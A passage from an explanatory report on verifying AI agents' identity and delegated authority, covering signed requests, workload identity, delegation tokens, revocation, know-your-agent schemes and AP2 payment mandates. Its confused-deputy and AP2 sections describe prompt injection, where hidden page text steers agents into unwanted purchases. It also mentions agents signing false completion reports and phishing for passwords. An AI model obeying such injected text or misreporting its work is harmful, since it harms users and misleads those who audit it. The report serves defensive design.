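Other large operators have been more tentative. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages when a user asks it to, and calls the arrangement experimental. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still advises sites to rely mainly on address lists and reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name belonging to a network address. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, according to a DataDome researcher cited by Rijo. At the end of that month, the researcher still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta.

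Fingerprint's *How to detect Grok Bot AI agent traffic* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok Bot stopped signing its requests around 9 October. The agent runs a real browser and can send its traffic through the user's own internet connection, so its software and address look like an ordinary user's. Fingerprint sells tools for detecting such agents and has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the case shows that an operator can stop signing whenever it likes.

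Sites can't treat a request as suspicious just because it is unsigned. Most requests have no signature, including nearly all those people make from their own browsers. A site can use Web Bot Auth to let in agents it knows, but it needs other methods to detect agents that don't identify themselves.

### Which program is running?

A signature made with an operator's key does not show which of the operator's programs used the key. Inside a company's own systems, *workload identity* provides this information. A workload is a running program, such as one copy of a shopping agent in a data centre.

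SPIFFE provides these identities without giving each program a permanent password. When a program starts and asks for an identity, a separate service on the same machine inspects it. The service might check which software package the program came from and which system account it runs under, then compare the results with a list approved by the company's administrators. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token containing its name. This identifies the program but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. If an agent is tricked into revealing its credentials, they will soon expire.

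Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a preview of a similar system in December 2026. AWS customers usually give permissions to a *role*, which any number of programs can share. Suppose a retailer runs one agent that answers questions about stock and another that issues refunds, both under the role "customer service". If one of them issues a £5,000 refund by mistake, the role alone does not show which. In the preview, AWS gives each agent its own identity, based on evidence from the service that runs it. The retailer can then see in its logs which agent acted, and can write a rule that only the refund agent may issue refunds. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* adds that agents can present these identities to outside services as SPIFFE certificates or tokens.

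An outside service still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. The retailer trusts AWS because it runs its agents there, but a seller who receives the same certificate has to judge whether AWS's checks, and the retailer's description of its own program, are good enough. The IETF is working on common formats to make such credentials easier to exchange. Its draft on workload credentials had reached its last call for comments by July 2026, and the remaining feedback concerned details, according to notes from an IETF meeting. A related draft that Sheffer (2026) announced in April combines a workload token with HTTP Message Signatures, so that a request could carry evidence of which program sent it.

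### Can anyone check which model is behind an agent?

A seller might prefer to bargain with an agent whose model has done well in safety tests. The easiest way to learn which model an agent uses is to ask its operator. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes login tokens with required fields for the agent's model, provider and instance. But an operator that advertises an expensive model and secretly runs a cheaper one can enter the expensive model's name in these fields.

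Nagabhushanaradhya also recommends that the token carry *attestation*, signed evidence about which software is running and on what machine. Attestation depends on a secure chip with a private key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The relying party sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of the software that the machine loaded. The relying party then checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches a published reference value. If that software also fingerprints the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, the same report can show which model is loaded. The developer could publish the reference fingerprint without revealing the weights.

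The proposal is a design without test results, and it faces a few practical problems. Many operators send text to a developer's servers instead of running a model themselves. Attesting the operator's machine would show only that it forwards text somewhere, so the developer would have to attest its own machines too. Every update to the model or the surrounding software changes the fingerprint, so someone has to keep the list of approved fingerprints current. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions that the operator gives the model.

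The hardware is not perfectly secure either. TEE.fail, a paper published in October 2025, showed that an attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel processors by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. With such a key, a dishonest operator could sign a report about software it was not running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most outsiders but not an operator that owns its machines.

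A tester can also check the agent's model without special hardware, by putting the same questions to it and to a reference copy and comparing the answers. Since models answer with some randomness, the tester has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the reference model, when asked to name a colour, says "blue" 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute says it 40% of the time. If the tester asks ten times and flags the model when "blue" comes up three times or fewer, the real model would be wrongly flagged 5.5% of the time, and the substitute would be caught only 38% of the time. If the tester asks 100 times and flags the model at 51 or fewer, the real model would be wrongly flagged about 4% of the time, and the substitute would be caught about 99% of the time.

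Practical tests compare whole answers to many prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tried one on models that had been altered, for example by storing their weights less precisely to save money. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%, so it would often miss a change. They then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. A watermark or a less precise copy of the same weights could also have caused the difference, so this doesn't show that those 11 services had swapped the model.

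A test like this suits an operator that wants to check its supplier, or an auditor with the operator's cooperation. It is little help to the marketplace seller, who sees only a few messages about the price of a washing machine. The operator's hidden instructions shape those messages, and the seller has no reference copy with the same instructions for comparison. For now, the seller mostly has to trust what the operator says about which model the agent runs on.

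### The person behind the agent

Even perfect evidence about the company, program and model would not show whether Ana authorised what the agent did. Web Bot Auth verifies an agent's provider but not whether its user authorised a particular action, as Biometric Update notes. A signed request from assistant.example looks much the same whether Ana asked for a washing machine, the agent misunderstood her, or a thief got into her account with the assistant.

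To illustrate the problem, Cloudflare describes Ezra, a human personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one of them disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who asked for it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can ban Ezra, but that also shuts out the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* explains that websites face the same problem with popular agents, each of which acts for a very large number of users.

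*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns that an agent working inside the user's own browser may look to the site like an ordinary logged-in customer. Agents that use borrowed passwords create a similar problem.

Meunier and Major deliberately leave the user out, cautioning that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. They suggest that keys represent a company, a role or an automated service instead. The protocol also does not define delegation, which they expect a separate specification to cover.

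## How can an agent prove who authorised it, and for what?

An agent that logs in with its user's password can do almost anything the user can, and the service records all of it under the user's name, as with Ana's two washing machines. Shared keys cause the same problem. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes an agent that processes expense reports with one fixed key. The log shows that the agent's account called the expenses system, but not whose expenses led to the call.

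Revoking a password is also clumsy, because changing it shuts out every other program that used it along with the agent. An agent that runs on the user's own computer can cause similar problems without being given a password. NIST warns that an agent with access to the local account can impersonate the user and has broad permissions from the start.

### How people give apps limited access

OAuth lets people give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. It typically works like this:

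1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's login page with a request to read bookings.
2. The traveller logs in there and approves the request, so the calendar never sees the password.
3. The airline gives the calendar a one-time code, which the calendar exchanges for an access token.
4. The calendar presents the token whenever it fetches the itinerary, and the airline checks that the token covers reading bookings.

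The traveller can later withdraw the calendar's access without changing the password.

*OpenID Connect* adds login to OAuth, and many "Sign in with" buttons use it. A service called an OpenID provider checks who the user is and signs an *ID token*, which identifies the user to another site. The access token in the example instead determines what the calendar may do.

An agent can use OAuth as the calendar does. But ordinary OAuth permissions are often as broad as "manage bookings" and don't specify a price or date. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, and NIST lists it among the standards that could keep agents' access narrow. An ordinary access token usually identifies the app that received it, but not which instance of an agent is using it.

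### Three tokens for one flight

South and colleagues propose one token for the agent and another for the user's permission. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the agent there, and signs a *delegation token* that refers to both the user's ID token and the agent's. A company that supplies assistants could register each new one automatically.

Suppose Ana wants her agent to book one flight from London to Lisbon for at most £200, leaving before 20 December. South and colleagues leave the exact format open, so this is one possible version, with many fields left out:

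```
User's ID token
    signer:         login.example
    user:           ana-4821
    expires:        7 Dec 2026, 18:00

Agent-ID token
    signer:         login.example
    agent:          assistant.example, instance 77c1
    agent's key:    p3Xw...
    expires:        7 Dec 2026, 18:00

Delegation token
    signer:         Ana
    user token:     fingerprint 9f3a...
    agent token:    fingerprint 52be...
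    permission:     book one flight, London to Lisbon
    price limit:    £200
    leaves before:  20 Dec 2026
    expires:        7 Dec 2026, 18:00
    revocation:     login.example/revoked
```

The two fingerprints prevent anyone from attaching Ana's permission to a different agent. Before selling a ticket, the airline would check that:

1. it trusts login.example, and the provider's signatures on both ID tokens are valid;
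2. Ana's signature on the delegation token is valid, and the fingerprints match the ID tokens;
3. the agent has signed the request with the private key that matches the key in its token;
4. no token has expired, and Ana has not revoked her permission;
5. the flight fits the route, price and date;
6. the agent has not already used this permission to book a flight.

To check Ana's signature, the airline needs her public key. An ordinary ID token doesn't contain it, so the provider would have to tell the airline which key is Ana's, and her phone would have to keep the private key safe. The agent's signature on the request guards against the use of stolen tokens. OAuth already has an extension for this, DPoP, which NIST recommends for agents as well as people.

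| Request to the airline | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £180 flight on 15 December | Accepted | It meets every limit |
| £240 flight on 15 December | Refused | It costs too much |
| £180 flight on 22 December | Refused | It leaves too late |
| £180 flight, requested at 19:00 | Refused | The tokens have expired |
| £180 flight, requested by another agent with copied tokens | Refused | That agent lacks the private key |
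| Second £180 flight from the same airline | Refused, if the airline kept a record of the first | Ana allowed one flight |
| Second £180 flight from a different airline | Probably accepted | The second airline doesn't know about the first booking |

A signature doesn't show how often an agent has used a permission. Ana could limit the token to a single airline, but then the agent couldn't shop around. A card company would see both payments and could enforce a total spending limit, which could be set in a signed payment mandate.

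### From a sentence to a set of limits

Ana would probably type something like "find me a cheap flight to Lisbon before the 20th, not too early" rather than fill in these fields herself. The operator could leave that sentence in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, but South and colleagues consider this too weak for anything that needs security. The model may misread the instruction, or text on a web page may override it. The airline can't see the instruction, so it can't help enforce it.

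Limits in a fixed format avoid these problems because ordinary software can check them and get the same answer every time. They work well for things that are easy to list, such as files, accounts and websites, but less well for open-ended tasks. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules, which the user then checks and corrects. In their example, a user lets an agent work on "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

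They did not test how reliably models do this. If the model drops "not too early", Ana may not notice, and a 6 a.m. flight will pass every check.

The agent's token can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent reads only text. A records portal treats the agent as the doctor and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

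### When one agent hires another

Suppose Ana's assistant hires a fare-finding agent from another company to choose and book the flight. The fare-finder can't use the assistant's tokens without the assistant's private key. If the assistant hands over the key too, the airline can't tell the two agents apart, and the log is no better than if they shared a password. The assistant needs a way to give the fare-finder part of its authority under the fare-finder's own name.

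Most designs for this follow one rule, that authority may only narrow at each step. The assistant may let the fare-finder spend £180 of Ana's £200, or require a flight before 18 December. It may not let the fare-finder spend £250 or book a hotel, because Ana never gave the assistant that authority. The real price limit is the lowest one in the chain:

min(£200, £180) = £180.

Without this rule, an agent could escape any limit by hiring another agent and granting it more.

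In OAuth's existing method, *token exchange*, the assistant sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the fare-finder. The standard lets the new token include an optional field, "act", that names the current actor and can also contain the earlier ones, though services are supposed to base their decisions on the current actor only and treat the rest as information. Prakash (2026) therefore goes too far in *AIP* by objecting that the new token has no record of the original chain. Prakash's stronger objection is that only the server can narrow a token, and a service in another company will accept the result only if the two companies have already arranged to trust each other's servers.

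Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets the agents extend the token themselves. Whoever starts the task signs a first block with the overall limits. Each agent that delegates adds a block with tighter limits and signs it with its own key. Adapted to Ana's flight, the token might contain:

| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ana | The assistant may search for and book a flight for up to £200 until 18:00, with at most three delegations |
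| Delegation | Ana's assistant | The fare-finder may do this for up to £180 until 14:00; purpose: "flight to Lisbon" |
| Completion | Fare-finder | Flight booked for £172, with a fingerprint of the result |

The signatures are linked, so the fare-finder can't raise its limit or remove the assistant's block. The airline can check the whole chain with the signers' public keys, without asking an authorisation server. If the assistant had written £250 in its block, the check would have failed. The completion block is less reliable because, by default, it is only the fare-finder's own report of what it did. The assistant or an outside auditor can add a signature after checking the result.

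The checks take very little time. In Prakash's tests, a token without delegations was 356 bytes long, and the faster of two implementations verified it in 0.049 milliseconds. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which one agent delegated a task to another, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average of 2.75 seconds, and the models took nearly all the rest. A separate test of tool calls ran on a single computer, so it did not include the delay of fetching another company's public key over the internet.

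Prakash also tried 600 attacks of six kinds, and AIP stopped them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds but allowed chains that were too long and delegations with no stated purpose. Both break rules that AIP itself introduces, so the comparison mainly shows that AIP enforces its own rules. AIP also requires only that the purpose not be empty, so an agent could write "x".

Like the three-token design, AIP does not limit total spending across agents, and leaves that to the software that runs them. Each token has its own budget and does not track what other agents have spent. If the assistant hires three fare-finders and gives each a £180 limit, every token is valid, and together they can spend £540. The cap on delegations limits the length of a chain, but not how many agents the assistant can hire directly.

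Many services would first have to start requiring authentication. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the servers required authentication.

### Cancelling a grant halfway through

Suppose Ana cancels at noon, while the fare-finder is still comparing flights. The airline can check the tokens without contacting anyone, which is fast but means it won't know she has cancelled.

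South and colleagues propose a delegation token that can include an address where services check whether the token is still valid. The check adds a request to every transaction, and the airline has to decide what to do when the address doesn't respond. Whoever runs the address also learns which services Ana's agent uses.

Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, with revocation lists as an option for high-security uses. This limits how long a cancelled or stolen permission can be used, but an agent can make many purchases in an hour. Long tasks also need fresh tokens. If Ana has to approve each one, the agent can't keep working while she sleeps. If a server renews them automatically, she has to reach that server to stop the agent. South and colleagues note that OAuth was designed to let access continue while the user is offline, which is convenient for a calendar app but riskier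 for an agent authorised to spend money.

Delegation makes cancelling harder still. After a token exchange, the fare-finder has a separate token, so the server has to record that this token came from Ana's grant and cancel it along with the grant. In an AIP chain, rejecting Ana's block would invalidate everything that depends on it, but each service still has to be notified to reject it.

Even immediate revocation would not undo what the agents had already done. If Ana had asked for a flight and a hotel, she might be left with a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay.

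### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. In the case that gave the problem its name, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output there, and the compiler overwrote the file.

Agents are especially easy to confuse because they read instructions and information in the same form. Suppose the fare-finder sees a suitable flight for £90, but a comparison site that earns commission has hidden a sentence on its page saying fares below £170 are no longer valid. The fare-finder books a £175 ticket. The airline finds genuine signatures, an unexpired grant and a price below £180, so it sells the ticket.

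Unlike the £900 television, this purchase is within the price limit, so it passes the check. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a manipulated agent may do something unintended without technically violating its permissions. The application then receives an authorised request from a valid identity. Prakash likewise does not expect a token to prevent misuse within the granted limits.

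NIST's answer, according to Biometric Update, is to combine several controls. For Ana's flight, they might work as follows:

- *Delegation*: the agent uses only the authority Ana gave it for this task, and not the wider access that its operator has.
- *Least privilege*: the grant covers only what the task needs. If Ana knows that flights usually cost about £100, a £120 limit would have stopped the £175 booking.
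- *Policy separation*: the limits are stored outside the model, where the model can't change them.
- *Deterministic access decisions*: ordinary code compares the price with the limit, so a persuasive web page has no effect on the result.

Together these measures reduce how much a confused agent can do, but they don't detect the confusion. They also help less when the harmful action looks just like the intended one. An agent that answers email needs permission to read messages and send replies, and those permissions may be enough to forward a bank statement to a stranger. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life, so that an agent filling in a personal form can't draw on work documents. This prevents some of the most damaging combinations of permissions.

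Another control is to ask Ana before the agent pays. She might well reject a £175 ticket if she also saw the £90 one. But NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. It compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password keeps sending login notifications until the victim approves one. An approval given out of habit is poor evidence that the user agreed to the payment.

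The requests themselves can be dangerous. MCP has a feature that lets agents ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST notes that an agent could use it to ask for a password. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information. Some AI companies are instead trying to have the user approve a plan in advance, with fewer interruptions later. This seems better suited to booking a flight than to tasks where the agent has to decide what to do as it goes.

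### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, took comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the centre usually waits until standards are more mature before starting such work. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Galluzzo counted about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

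The concept paper leaned the same way. It considered standards including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. NIST's post of 27 August argued that many of the problems with agents are old ones that companies could reduce with existing tools.

On 27 October NIST followed this with its ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets call for:

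- an accountable identity for every agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- access that is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- human involvement when the stakes rise;
- a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try;
- a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent can't alter.

The designs of South and colleagues and of Prakash do much to give agents distinct identities and minimal, temporary access, but less to support revocation. AIP's completion blocks also do not provide a full record, because adding one is optional and a dishonest agent can sign a false report.

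In its August post, NIST identifies some gaps in current standards. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that would tie a consumer agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also says there may be no standard for making human approval both usable and secure. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry narrowed authority from one service to the next. Prakash objects that they work only among services that already trust each other and don't define how authority should narrow.

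The centre plans to demonstrate the tenets in company and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with working examples. Galluzzo says it will begin with the basic requirements of identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them.

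## What do know-your-agent schemes check?

When Ana opens a bank account, the bank must check who she is before it handles her money. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes would apply similar checks to her shopping agent. A shop that has never dealt with Ana or her agent could then rely on whoever did the checks, such as a card network or a credit bureau, instead of checking every agent itself.

### From customers to agents

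Banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks begin before an account opens. A US bank collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verifies them against documents or a credit bureau's records. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify the people who own or control it. The bank also checks names against sanctions lists and keeps monitoring the account. If a student's account suddenly receives $80,000 from several foreign companies, the bank's software should flag it, and an employee then decides whether to report it to the authorities.

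The documents may change. US regulators issued a statement in September 2026 on banks accepting digital credentials. But a digital driving licence would still identify Ana, not the agent she uses.

Tomer Jordi Chaffer applied the idea to agents in a 2025 paper. In a short summary, Chaffer calls for giving every agent a verifiable identity, tracking its behaviour and writing rules into its software, so that the rules can be enforced before harm occurs. *AgentFacts* (2025) also presented KYA as the counterpart of KYC. It proposed a standard description of each agent, in which different authorities vouch for different facts and each fact expires unless renewed.

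Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity-checking company Socure, brought the idea to a wider audience in January 2026 with a World Economic Forum article, *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* (Ayers, 2026). He wants a KYA scheme to establish what the agent is, what it may do and for whom, and who is responsible for its actions. The scheme should also monitor the agent continuously. Ayers insists that KYA depends on good checks of the person behind the agent. If a thief opens an account with Ana's stolen documents, even a flawless KYA check would link the thief's agent to Ana.

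### Five things to check

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives a more detailed version, which divides KYA into five checks. The table applies them to Ana's agent when it shops for a washing machine.

| Check | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | A lasting identifier, the operator's name and a link to Ana |
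| Capability | What can the agent technically do? | Its model version, tools and test results |
| Authority | What may it do? | Ana's permission to spend up to £400, and a way to withdraw it |
| Provenance | How did this particular order come about? | Ana's instruction, the data the agent used, the tools it called and the receipt |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right the order? | A pause control, a responsible person and a dispute procedure |

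Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. An agent with Ana's card details can buy a television even if she hasn't authorized the purchase.

Provenance is probably the hardest to establish. In the case of the £900 television, a full record of what the agent read would reveal the hidden instructions if someone checked it, but it would also expose Ana's private conversation with her assistant. Gong says the record need not be public, as long as the firm can reconstruct it and auditors can see it. No common format for such records exists yet.

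Gong writes mainly about financial firms, which can collect all this evidence about agents they run themselves. But a seller dealing with Ana's agent for the first time has only the information in the agent's credentials.

### What the schemes verify

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise agents that Visa has approved. It builds on the same signed web requests as Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of data an agent sends: whether it is there to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment details. The shop, or a company that handles its traffic, checks the signature against Visa's register.

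Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature ensures the agent comes from a trustworthy source. That depends on how carefully Visa decides which agents to approve.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, both card schemes let shops identify a registered agent, distinguish browsing from buying, and link the agent to a consumer. Cloudflare also says a thief can't replay an agent's requests under these schemes, a protection that is optional in ordinary Web Bot Auth.

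The other four schemes in the table have different starting points. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record what a buyer has approved. KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, combines verified identity claims and payment information in a single token, so that an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in one step, as South explains. The credit bureau Experian describes its Agent Trust as a lasting link between a verified person, their device and their agent. KYA-OS is an open specification for identifying agents and recording delegation. In the table, a dash marks a check that the scheme's published descriptions don't mention.

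| Scheme | Operator | Principal | Authority | Spending limit | Conduct over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Signature from an agent on Visa's register | Whether the user has an account with the shop | Whether the agent wants to browse or buy | — | — |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registered agent | Link to a consumer | Browse or buy, with a record of what the user authorised | — | — |
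| AP2 | Agent's key, named in the user's approval | Signature by the user or a trusted operator | Permitted products and shops | Per purchase and in total | — |
| KYAPay | Verified identity claims | Builds on checks of people and companies | Intent that the agent declares | — | — |
| Experian Agent Trust | Register of agents | Verified person and device | Token linking the agent to that person | — | Trust score based on behaviour |
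| KYA-OS | Cryptographic identifier for the agent | Identity of the human buyer | Delegation credential with a stated scope | If the scope includes one | Audit log at the highest of three levels |

The entries under "Authority" differ a lot in strength. In Visa's scheme, the agent itself declares that it has come to buy. An AP2 approval can carry the user's signature and state what the agent may buy, which makes it much better evidence in a dispute. A shop could use Visa's scheme to help decide which agents to let onto its site, and AP2 to help decide which orders to accept.

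The schemes are also at different stages. By the end of 2025, Visa and Mastercard had both processed live purchases made by agents, and Visa offers its protocol to merchants and independent developers. AP2 reached version 0.2 in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance is now developing it further. But *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no complete public deployment was available to test that summer.

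Agent Trust was still in development, with no launch date, when The Paypers reported its announcement. Its partners now include DataDome, which joined in October to monitor how agents behave during a visit and says it can assess each session in under two milliseconds, according to Rijo (2026), in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*. KYA-OS is at an earlier stage. The identity company Vouched donated it in March, and a task force is refining it and building prototypes, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*.

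Most of these promoters sell the checks or earn money from the payments. Socure, Vouched and Experian sell identity verification, DataDome sells bot detection, and the card networks profit when agents use cards. Their financial interest is a reason to ask for results, though it doesn't make the schemes bad. The Paypers' *Experian adds Akamai to Agent Trust partner ecosystem* reports Experian's claim that its existing services help clients avoid $15–19 billion in fraud losses a year. That figure is for checks on people, so it isn't evidence of how many dishonest agents the new scheme would stop or how many honest ones it would turn away.

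### A disputed pair of shoes

AP2 is the easiest scheme to follow through a dispute because its specification sets out who signs and keeps each record. A signed approval in AP2 is called a *mandate*. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers what it may pay. Each can be *open*, setting limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, approving one particular purchase.

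AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample order for limited-edition gold sneakers. Suppose the buyer is Ana, who will be in a meeting when the shoes go on sale:

1. Ana's agent drafts two open mandates. One allows it to order a single pair of these shoes, in women's size 9, from one named shop. The other allows it to pay that shop up to $200. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
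2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows Ana the limits. She approves them, and the software signs the mandates.
3. The shop offers the shoes for $199, with standard delivery and 30-day returns, and signs the offer.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this offer. In the sample, it does this within 20 seconds of Ana's approval.
5. The company that supplies Ana's payment details checks the payment mandates. The shop checks that its offer matches the checkout mandates, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt. Its payment processor signs another.

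If Ana had stayed at her screen, she could have approved the final offer herself, and the open mandates would have been unnecessary.

AP2 also supports repeated purchases within a total budget. Suppose Ana allows $1,000 and her agent has already spent $400 and $450. A further $200 order would bring the total to

$400 + $450 + $200 = $1,050,

so the company checking the payment, which has to keep the running total, must refuse it.

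Now suppose the shoes arrive and Ana disputes the charge. The shop has the checkout mandates and its receipt, which include the product and the price. The company that supplies her payment details, the shop's payment processor and possibly the card network have the payment mandates and the other receipt. Ana's agent should have all of these records. The two sets can be matched because both contain a fingerprint of the offer the shop signed. If the shop later changed "30-day returns" to "no returns" in its copy, the fingerprint would no longer match.

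This arrangement protects Ana's privacy, since her bank doesn't automatically learn what she bought. But the bank must therefore ask the shop or the agent for the checkout mandate before it can judge the dispute. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an automatic way to retrieve the mandate would be very useful, but leaves this for a later version.

How much the records help depends on what Ana's complaint is.

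| Ana's complaint | What the records establish |
|---|---|
| The shoes cost too much | Her limit was $200 and the price was $199 |
| They are the wrong shoes | Which product she approved and which the shop offered, but not what was in the box |
| They never arrived | The shop accepted the order, but may not have delivered it |
| The agent misunderstood her | Which limits she approved, but not the conversation that led to them |
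| She never approved anything | Someone signed the limits, possibly on her behalf |

The last complaint is hard to settle. Under AP2, Ana may sign in step 2 with her own key, or the shop may accept the signature of a trusted operator that has recorded her approval. The open mandates in the sample carry the label of an operator's key. An operator's signature proves that the operator vouched for Ana's approval, but the operator has an interest in the outcome if she denies having approved. A signature from a key on her own phone would be better evidence, although someone else could have been holding the phone.

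### Who bears the loss?

According to its documentation, AP2 provides evidence that can help payment networks set rules on liability. It does not decide who is liable, and its specification leaves the handling of disputes to others.

Some cases seem straightforward. If the company that supplies Ana's payment details had approved a $250 payment, it would have failed to make a check AP2 requires, so it should probably bear the loss. If Ana dislikes the shoes, she can return them within 30 days.

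The difficult case is a purchase that fits the limits but that Ana never wanted. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but a purchase by someone with the cardholder's actual or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. Ana gave her agent authority to buy, and the better the mandate proves this, the weaker her claim may become. Online shops often bear the cost of card fraud, so they have good reason to want such proof.

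Such purchases could result from an attack. Aviv and colleagues built a test version of AP2 and catalogued 48 threats to it. Eight scored as high-risk in at least one arrangement of the software, and the team's five demonstrations covered all eight. AP2 protects mandates once someone has signed them, but not the product data, messages and tool results that shape them beforehand. An attacker who can lead the agent to draft the wrong mandate therefore doesn't need to forge a signature.

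In the sample, Ana named one product from one shop, so the agent had little to choose. If she had asked for "good running shoes under $200", the agent would have picked the shoes for the mandate, and a dishonest product page could have influenced its choice. Ana would then have approved a list that looked reasonable.

Like AP2, Mastercard's equivalent record (Verifiable Intent) doesn't inspect what the merchant tells the agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) classes it as proof for settling disputes, not as a way to prevent bad purchases.

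### Face and palm scans

A few schemes try to strengthen the link between an agent and a person with a face or palm scan. When Ana registers her agent, a scanner turns the image of her palm into a numerical template. The scheme then issues a credential that links the template, or a record that the scan succeeded, to the agent's key. If the scanner can detect photographs and other fakes, the credential is good evidence that a living person with that palm was present at registration.

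The credential is much weaker evidence about anything the agent does later. Suppose Ana scans her palm on Monday, and on Thursday hidden text on a web page leads her agent to order a television. The credential is still valid and still matches her palm, as it would if she had lent her phone to a nephew or if someone had paid her $50 to register an agent and hand it over.

A scan at the moment of approval is more useful. AP2's trusted surface can ask for one before it signs, and if Ana is approving a final order, the scan relates to a particular product and price. The shop normally doesn't receive the scan, because the phone compares the face or fingerprint itself and then unlocks a signing key. If the shop can't tell whether an order fits the open mandate, it can also return an error, which brings Ana back to approve the order herself.

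Even then, the scan shows that Ana was there, but not that she read the screen. And if she has to scan her face for every small purchase, she has lost much of the benefit of using an agent.

### How well do customer checks work in banking?

*AgentFacts* credits KYC with having solved coordination problems in finance. Ayers more cautiously concedes that KYC did not eliminate fraud or financial crime. The record of banks' customer checks suggests that even Ayers may overstate how well KYC has worked.

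In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members and other institutions about their controls against money laundering. In 2017 they had spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on this work. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, the number of follow-ups would be

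640,000 × 0.04 = 25,600,

or one for every 625 alerts. The institute was arguing for lighter rules, and a report can be useful to investigators who never contact the bank. Still, most of this effort evidently went into looking at innocent transactions.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that, despite banks' identity checks, authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate reflects the whole effort against money laundering, including the police and the courts, so the identity checks are not solely to blame. It also excludes crimes that the checks deter, which nobody can observe directly.

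A third study is closer to the problem KYA would face. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They emailed about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that register companies for clients. International standards called for these firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

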